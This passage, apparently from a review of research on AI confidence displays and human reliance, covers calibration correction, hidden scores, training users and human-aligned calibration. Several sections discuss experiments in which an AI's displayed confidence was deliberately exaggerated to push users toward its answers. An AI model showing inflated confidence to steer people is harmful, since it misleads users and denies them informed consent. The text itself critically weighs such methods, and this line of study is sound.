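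A test with real corrected scores was less encouraging. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 150 online workers an AI's rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. They showed another 175 an AI's estimates of whether borrowers would repay and asked how likely they would be to approve the loans. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the real outcome after each one. Correcting the AI's probabilities cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People reported no more trust in the corrected AI than in the uncorrected one, and their decisions followed its probabilities about as closely. Decisions followed the AI more closely only after a further adjustment for how people perceive probabilities.

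This result is weaker evidence about the effects of correction than it seems, because Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between people's decisions and the AI's probabilities. If every rain forecast is ten points too high, correcting them could lead people to rightly cancel fewer outings without changing the correlation. The original errors were also fairly small. The study gives good reason to doubt that people notice better calibration, but it doesn't show whether correction led to better decisions.

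Correction can also take the user's own confidence into account. An AI's 70% may be accurate on average but too high when the user is doubtful and too low when the user is sure. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) studied this with 703 people who guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. Players gave their own confidence, saw the AI's and could then change their guess, winning or losing a point each round. For one group, the researchers adjusted the AI's scores to fit the confidence of earlier players.

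Players with the adjusted scores made the best available guess about two percentage points more often than players with the original ones. The evidence for this was strong when their first guess had been the best one, but weak when it hadn't. The gain was small for the amount of work involved, since the adjustment relied on data from 302 other players. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer adjustments and more data to help more.

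If nobody can correct the scores, a developer could hide them. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested this with a well-calibrated AI that was right 75% of the time. They had 94 people predict the incomes of 20 individuals from census records, without feedback. People who couldn't see the AI's confidence over-relied on the AI more and under-relied on it less than people who could, and their accuracy was not significantly different. Since hiding accurate scores didn't significantly change accuracy, hiding badly inflated ones might well improve it. The earlier experiment with image classifiers supports this, because people with the weakest and worst-calibrated AI did better when they couldn't see its confidence.

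Another option is to show a neutral label. In the puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people responded appropriately to the AI's advice 43% of the time when its confidence was labeled medium, close to the 47% for labels that matched the AI's correctness and far above the 25% for labels that didn't. However, the medium label appeared on only five puzzles, which may have differed from the rest. Hiding or flattening the scores also removes any information they carry about which answers are likely to be wrong, so it suits an AI with poor discrimination much better than one whose scores are merely too high.

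### Track records and prompts

A track record gives users an accurate overall figure to compare with an inflated confidence score. In the speed-dating experiment, high confidence had no detectable effect on switching once people had seen how many of the AI's first 20 predictions were right. Reading about past accuracy seems to help less. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were told the AI's past accuracy but were still far less accurate themselves. Everyone in that study received the figure, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without it. A track record also doesn't help users tell which individual answers to doubt.

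People can ignore an accurate display of an AI's reliability. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, analysed data from 116 people who looked for potholes with a simulated drone. At each checkpoint, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% of the time once a storm began, and an on-screen indicator always showed its current reliability. Participants never learned the correct answers. Those who saw only the indicator inspected 15% of images themselves before the storm and 22% during it, which is not a significant change.

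Other participants also received a prompt if they kept choosing the automatic inspection when the drone's reliability was lower than people's expected accuracy by eye. Depending on the group, the prompt was a warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon face on the drone or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." The sentence worked best. People who saw it inspected 63% of the images themselves during the storm and were better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them.

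People who received the prompt were right 72% of the time during the storm, compared with 60% for people who received no prompt, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups (p = 0.18). The improvement is probably still real. People were right about 88% of the time when they looked for themselves in the later part of the storm, so raising the share of personal inspections from 22% to 63% should add about 16 points. The groups had only 18 to 29 members, and the comparison covered six checkpoints each. A more serious problem is that 78 of the 194 people who started were excluded because they flew off course and ran out of time.

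Prompts can help when people overlook an accurate indicator, as they did with the drone, but they don't correct an overconfident AI's display, which shows a wrong number that people believe. Okamura and Yamada's method works only if the system uses the AI's true reliability. Suppose an AI shows 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time, and its user is right 75% of the time. A system that used the 80% figure would not warn the user against overreliance. If it also prompted against underreliance, as the method allows, it would push the user toward the AI's answer, which is less likely to be right.

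Later prompting systems are more selective. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, which predicts how a confidence cue would affect a user's reliance and uses the prediction to decide when to show the cue. This could save people from constantly watching a display, but a badly inflated score would still mislead them whenever it appeared.

### Training people to judge themselves

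Since people weigh an AI's confidence against their own, another approach is to help them judge their own accuracy better. Ma and colleagues first compared three ways of doing this with 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. Asking people why they might be wrong improved the match between their confidence and accuracy, but they found it tiring. Letting them bet on their answers didn't improve the match. Feedback on their calibration also improved the match, without making the task less pleasant. People who received this feedback made 20 practice predictions, learned after each whether they had been right and suitably confident, and then saw a summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy.

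The researchers then gave this training to 57 people and compared them with 60 untrained people. Each person made 20 predictions with a calibrated AI and received no further feedback. The trained group under-relied on the AI less and was more accurate, but it did not over-rely on the AI significantly less.

Much of this benefit may have come from practice at predicting incomes. The trained group had seen 20 extra profiles with the correct answers, while the untrained group had seen only a few demonstrations. Before seeing the AI's advice, trained people were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. People who make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to reject good advice, so their measured underreliance falls even if they are no better at deciding whom to believe. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed,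 which test that decision most directly.

Training also had a drawback. Trained people more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but trained people made significantly more errors than untrained ones when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the AI's calibration before training its users. They did not test a miscalibrated AI, but an inflated score could be especially likely to mislead people who have learned to compare confidence levels carefully.

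Practising with an AI that shows miscalibrated probabilities can also improve people's own calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They made 100 judgements, seeing the correct answer after each, then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally took a test without feedback or AI. The AI's original probabilities were too cautious for its accuracy. People who saw them began giving less extreme estimates, and their calibration error on the test fell by about a third. People who saw corrected probabilities or only the AI's answers did not improve.

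The novices were right only about 70% of the time at first, so a cautious AI was a better example for them to follow than one that was justifiably almost certain. The experiment did not measure whether their better calibration led them to rely on an AI more sensibly. It showed that correcting an AI's displayed confidence can remove a benefit, at least when users know much less than the AI.

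## Can a miscalibrated display ever lead to better decisions?

Overstating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions if the AI is much more accurate than they are and they give its advice too little weight. One set of experiments supports this claim, which is the strongest argument against treating calibration as the only goal. But those experiments were short, gave people no feedback, and do not show whether a calibrated display would have worked as well.

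### Why exaggeration can help

An overconfident display can improve a decision when the user gives the AI's advice too little weight. Suppose an AI is 75% likely to be right about a question with two possible answers, and a user is 65% sure of the other answer. If the two judgements are independent, their log-odds can be compared directly. The AI's are 1.10 and the user's are 0.62, so the AI's answer is more likely to be right (about 62%). A user who gives the AI's advice half the weight they should counts it as 0.55 and keeps the less likely answer. If the AI displayed 90% instead, the displayed log-odds would be 2.20. The user would halve that to 1.10, the correct value, and switch to the AI's answer.

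The same display would mislead someone who weighs advice correctly. A user who is 80% sure of the other answer should keep it when the AI is 75% likely to be right, but would switch if the AI displayed 90%.

People often underuse advice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a correct answer. The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show which mistake led to more wrong answers. Simulations in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) show that a general push to take more of the AI's advice raises accuracy when the AI is much better than the person and lowers it when the AI is worse.

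### How the distortion was chosen

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used four tasks, each with 32 two-option questions. People judged the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They marked their answer on a scale that ran from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then move their mark. The researchers told participants the AI was about 80% accurate but gave no feedback on individual questions. The AI's answers were actually the average answers of an earlier group of people, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074.

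Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected answers from 49 to 79 people per task. People moved their mark on only about half of the questions, so the researchers used one small neural network to predict whether a person would move it and another to predict how far. The inputs to both were the person's initial confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agreed, and personal details such as age and education.

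The researchers then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would give the best final answers according to this model. If $A$ is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in its chosen answer, the new display is

$$\text{displayed confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}$$

The term $\alpha$ stretches the scale and $\beta$ raises every score. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the scores unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, 50% becomes 73%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. The search produced a large $\beta$, so the AI never appeared nearly undecided. However, the researchers didn't allow $\beta$ to be negative, so the search could not have produced a setting that lowered the AI's least certain scores while raising the rest.

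### How much people gained

Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 new participants per task in the United States either the AI's original confidence or the exaggerated version. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports a gain in accuracy of about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a repeat with 50 people per task in the United Kingdom, exaggeration added 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was significant in the combined data (p = 0.009), though two thirds of the 300 people did the two tasks on which the AI was most accurate.

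The data that the researchers collected before the test show why those tasks were favourable.

| Task | People alone | People after original advice | AI alone | AI right when it disagrees with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 57% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes people's errors are independent of the AI's. On paintings, people could have reached 90% accuracy by accepting every AI answer, but they reached only 75.5%. Persuading them to switch to the AI's answer more often would gain about five right answers for each one lost. On sarcasm, it would gain only about four for every three lost.

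This also explains why a ten-point exaggeration did harm in the earlier city experiment, where the AI was only about five points more accurate than people working alone.

Vodrahalli and colleagues based their AI's advice on the average of many people's answers, which probably made exaggerating its confidence safer than it would be with a real AI. When that average is wrong, most individuals are usually wrong too, so few people have a right answer to abandon when the AI confidently gives bad advice. A real AI can make mistakes that most people wouldn't, and exaggerating its confidence in those would do more harm.

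### Would an honest display have worked as well?

The researchers told participants that the AI was about 80% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the paintings and 87.5% of the cities, the two tasks where exaggerating the AI's confidence helped most. Some of the benefit may have come from offsetting that understatement, in which case stating the true accuracy might have had a similar effect.

A smaller test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 100 people the painting task with one of four displays, two of which never varied.

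| Display | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain after adjustment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 |
| Exaggerated confidence | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 |
| Always about 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 |
| Always about 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 |

The adjustment accounts for differences in people's first answers, because the groups did not start out equally good at the task.

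Both constant displays helped about as much as the exaggerated one, although neither indicated which answers to doubt. One of them showed 75%, which *understates* the accuracy of an AI that is right 90% of the time, so overconfidence can't have been essential, at least on this task. None of the three altered displays ever showed a confidence near 50%, so none gave people an excuse to ignore the AI on difficult paintings. These results suggest that a constant 90%, which would have been perfectly calibrated, would have helped about as much. But nobody tested it, and groups of 23 to 28 people are too small to rank the displays.

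### Adjusting for how people perceive probabilities

Nizri and colleagues took their distortion from a general theory instead of fitting it to users. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If the true probability is $p$, the perceived one is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

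Nizri and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. At that value, a stated 91% feels like 80%. They approximately reversed the formula so that the displayed numbers would feel like the calibrated ones. A calibrated 20% was displayed as 13%, 50% as 56%, and 80% as 94%.

In both the rain and loan experiments, people's decisions followed this display significantly more closely than they followed the calibrated one. But the experiments measured this with a correlation, which more extreme numbers tend to raise even if people are no better at using them. This is because random variation in people's ratings matters less when the numbers are further apart.

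One comparison group in these experiments saw similar numbers, but chance determined the outcomes, so the numbers had no predictive value. This group trusted the AI least, and its decisions followed the display less closely. Over 20 cases with feedback, people apparently noticed when the display was unrelated to the outcomes, although they didn't notice when the researchers corrected an ordinary calibration error.

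Understating confidence can also help when the goal is instead to teach people how unsure to be. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, novices who learned from a cautious display did not become significantly better at recognizing cancerous cells than people who saw the other displays, so the cautious display mainly improved their calibration.

### What happens when users find out?

Vodrahalli and colleagues treated each person's behaviour as fixed but acknowledge that real users might adapt. In the dot experiment on learning, people who got feedback corrected for inflated confidence within 50 answers. Once users read a displayed 90% as 75%, the developer has to exaggerate more to get the same effect, and there is little room to do so because the scale ends at 100%.

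Exaggeration also turns hesitant errors into confident ones. In the betting game, a few confident errors made people cautious long after the errors stopped. Participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks got no feedback, so they never learned which confident answers were wrong. A developer could see the same gains in the first session and lose them over the following month.

Telling users about the exaggeration may remove its benefit. In the city experiment, people who were warned that the AI was overconfident discounted its scores too much and gained hardly any accuracy. If the exaggeration helps only users who don't know about it, the developer can't get their informed consent without losing the benefit.

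Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users, and say that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They also describe the altered confidence as a possible "nudge", a change in presentation that steers people's choices without restricting them. This comparison makes the method seem more benign than it is, because an AI that displays 80% for an answer with a 70% chance of being right gives users false information, unlike a canteen that puts fruit at eye level.

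In the Stanford HAI article, James Zou, one of the researchers, defends the approach by arguing that accurate but vague advice is useless if people ignore it, and that no display can prevent every mistake. Both points are true and are good reasons to judge a display by the decisions people make with it, but neither is a reason for the user not to know what the number means.

Users may also need the true number for a purpose the developer didn't foresee. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple who might move their outdoor wedding indoors for a 30% chance of rain. Someone planning a walk might accept the same risk. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that a developer could choose the distortion to avoid especially serious errors, but one distortion can't suit both the couple and the walker. A display that turns 75% into 90% would mislead a patient who will accept a treatment only if the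 AI is at least 90% sure.

A more honest option would be to keep the probability accurate and add a separate recommendation, such as "we strongly suggest switching". Developers could adjust the recommendation to how people behave without misstating the probability. It is an open question whether this would persuade people as well as an inflated percentage.

### When calibrated confidence isn't enough

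Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. By "sensible" they mean that a user who would act at some level of confidence would also act if they and the AI were both more confident.

For example, suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether patients would benefit from a treatment. The doctor's confidence is low or high, the AI displays 40% or 60% confidence, and each combination covers a group of 50 patients. Treating a group is the right decision if more than half of its patients would benefit.

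| | AI displays 40% | AI displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 20% benefit | 76% benefit |
| Doctor's confidence high | 60% benefit | 44% benefit |
| All patients | 40% benefit | 60% benefit |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, as the last row shows, and patients benefit slightly more often when the doctor's confidence is high (52% against 48%). But when the doctor's confidence is high, the best policy is to treat if the AI shows 40% and not if it shows 60%, which no sensible doctor would guess. The best policy leads to 136 right decisions out of 200, compared with 130 for the best policy that never treats higher confidence as a reason not to act.

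The problem is that the AI's confidence is right on average but wrong at each level of the doctor's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a condition they call human-alignment. If $h$ is the user's confidence that the outcome will occur and $b$ is the AI's, then

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid h,b)\le P(\text{outcome}\mid h',b') \quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

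The condition is that the outcome never becomes less likely when the user and the AI both become more confident. When this holds, a sensible policy can be the best one. A developer can meet the condition by calibrating the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence. The doctor in the example would then see 20%, 76%, 60% or 44%.

This requires more calibration, so it doesn't support exaggerating confidence. It is awkward, though, because the system has to ask for the user's opinion first, and two doctors who disagree about a patient would see different numbers from the same AI.

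Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked their theory against 15,063 predictions by 471 people on the tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with the AI's help did better than the AI alone only on the city task, where the AI came closest to meeting the condition. With just four tasks, many other differences could explain this result, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution.

Their later card game tested the idea directly. Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the game varied how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's by controlling which cards they saw. When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. That is far more than the two points that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez gained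 by adjusting the AI's scores. But the larger figure probably overstates the benefit of alignment. The game showed the worst-aligned group cards that resembled the AI's estimate, so the estimate also gave them less new information.

Alignment should also make it easier to learn to use an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ decisions. With $H$ levels of user confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, regret in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HBT}$. With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm can keep it to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, which doesn't depend on $B$. A user with three levels of confidence facing an AI with eight would have 24 combinations to learn about without alignment, but only three cut-offs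 with it. These results describe an ideal learner who sees every outcome, so they don't show how fast people would learn.

### Discrimination as a goal

Li and Steyvers (2025) argue that developers should optimize an AI's discrimination as well as its accuracy. They describe the best policy for a user as switching to the AI's answer once its displayed confidence reaches the level at which the AI is as likely to be right as the user.

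To calculate this level, they assume that the log-odds of the AI's confidence follow one bell curve for right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and another for wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. Both have standard deviation $\sigma$. If the user's chance of being right is $c_h$ and the AI's overall accuracy is $\theta$, the switch point $c^*$ is

$$\ln\frac{c^*}{1-c^*}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_1-\mu_0}\left(\ln\frac{c_h}{1-c_h}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right)+\frac{\mu_1+\mu_0}{2}$$

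An AI that is right 66% of the time, with $\mu_0 = 0$, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, has an AUC of 0.76. Someone who is 55% sure of a different answer should switch when this AI displays at least 51%. Someone who is 75% sure should switch only at 72% or higher, and someone who is 90% sure only at 88% or higher.

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, 110 people each made 100 judgements about animations of coloured dots and learned the correct colour after each judgement. Each person had help from one of five AIs, and each AI assisted 21 to 23 people.

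| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Best possible for someone always 55% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

(The last column follows from Li and Steyvers's formula. People can beat it by knowing when their own answers are good.)

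With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.99. The AI that was right 55% of the time was no more accurate than its users, but it also raised their final accuracy to 78% because they could tell when to follow it. It helped significantly more than each of the three AIs that had higher accuracy but lower AUCs.

Most of the benefit came at the top of the range, though. Going from no discrimination to an AUC of 0.76 added only two points, and real systems such as GPT-6 Sol fall well short of 0.99. Discrimination also does little for someone who knows almost nothing about a subject, since they should follow the AI whether or not it seems sure.

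Poor discrimination is an obstacle on harder tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with more than 420 people on questions about factual knowledge, long texts and deception. They calibrated the confidence of both and used it to decide whose answer to accept. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%.

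On 8.9% of all questions, the AI was wrong and people were right, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added 8.9 points. The actual rules added 0.4 points, and the study had almost no chance of distinguishing so small a gain from zero. The AI's confidence was about the same for its right and wrong answers, and on the deception questions its AUC was about 0.50. People did nearly as well as the AI on some of those questions, so knowing when to overrule it would have been especially useful there, but calibrating the scores could not provide that information.

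### Which errors can a user undo?

The switch-point formula shows why a consistent shift is the less serious fault. If an AI adds 1 to the log-odds of every confidence score, $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and the log-odds of the switch point all rise by 1. The user whose switch point was 72% should now use 87%, and will then make exactly the same decisions as before. Vodrahalli and colleagues used this kind of distortion, so someone who knew their $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could recover the original confidence from the displayed one.

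In principle, a user can undo any distortion that still shows different scores differently, even one that reverses the scale. In practice, the user has to know what the distortion is, it has to stay the same from one task to the next, and the differences between scores have to remain visible. If an AI's scores of 97%, 98% and 99% all appear as "high", users can't tell which score the label stands for.

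Users can't correct for an AI's confidence if it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, for example, the puzzle AI's confidence labels were misleading almost as often as they were appropriate. If such an AI is right 66% of the time, someone who is right 55% of the time on every kind of question can do no better than 66% with its help, whatever numbers it displays.
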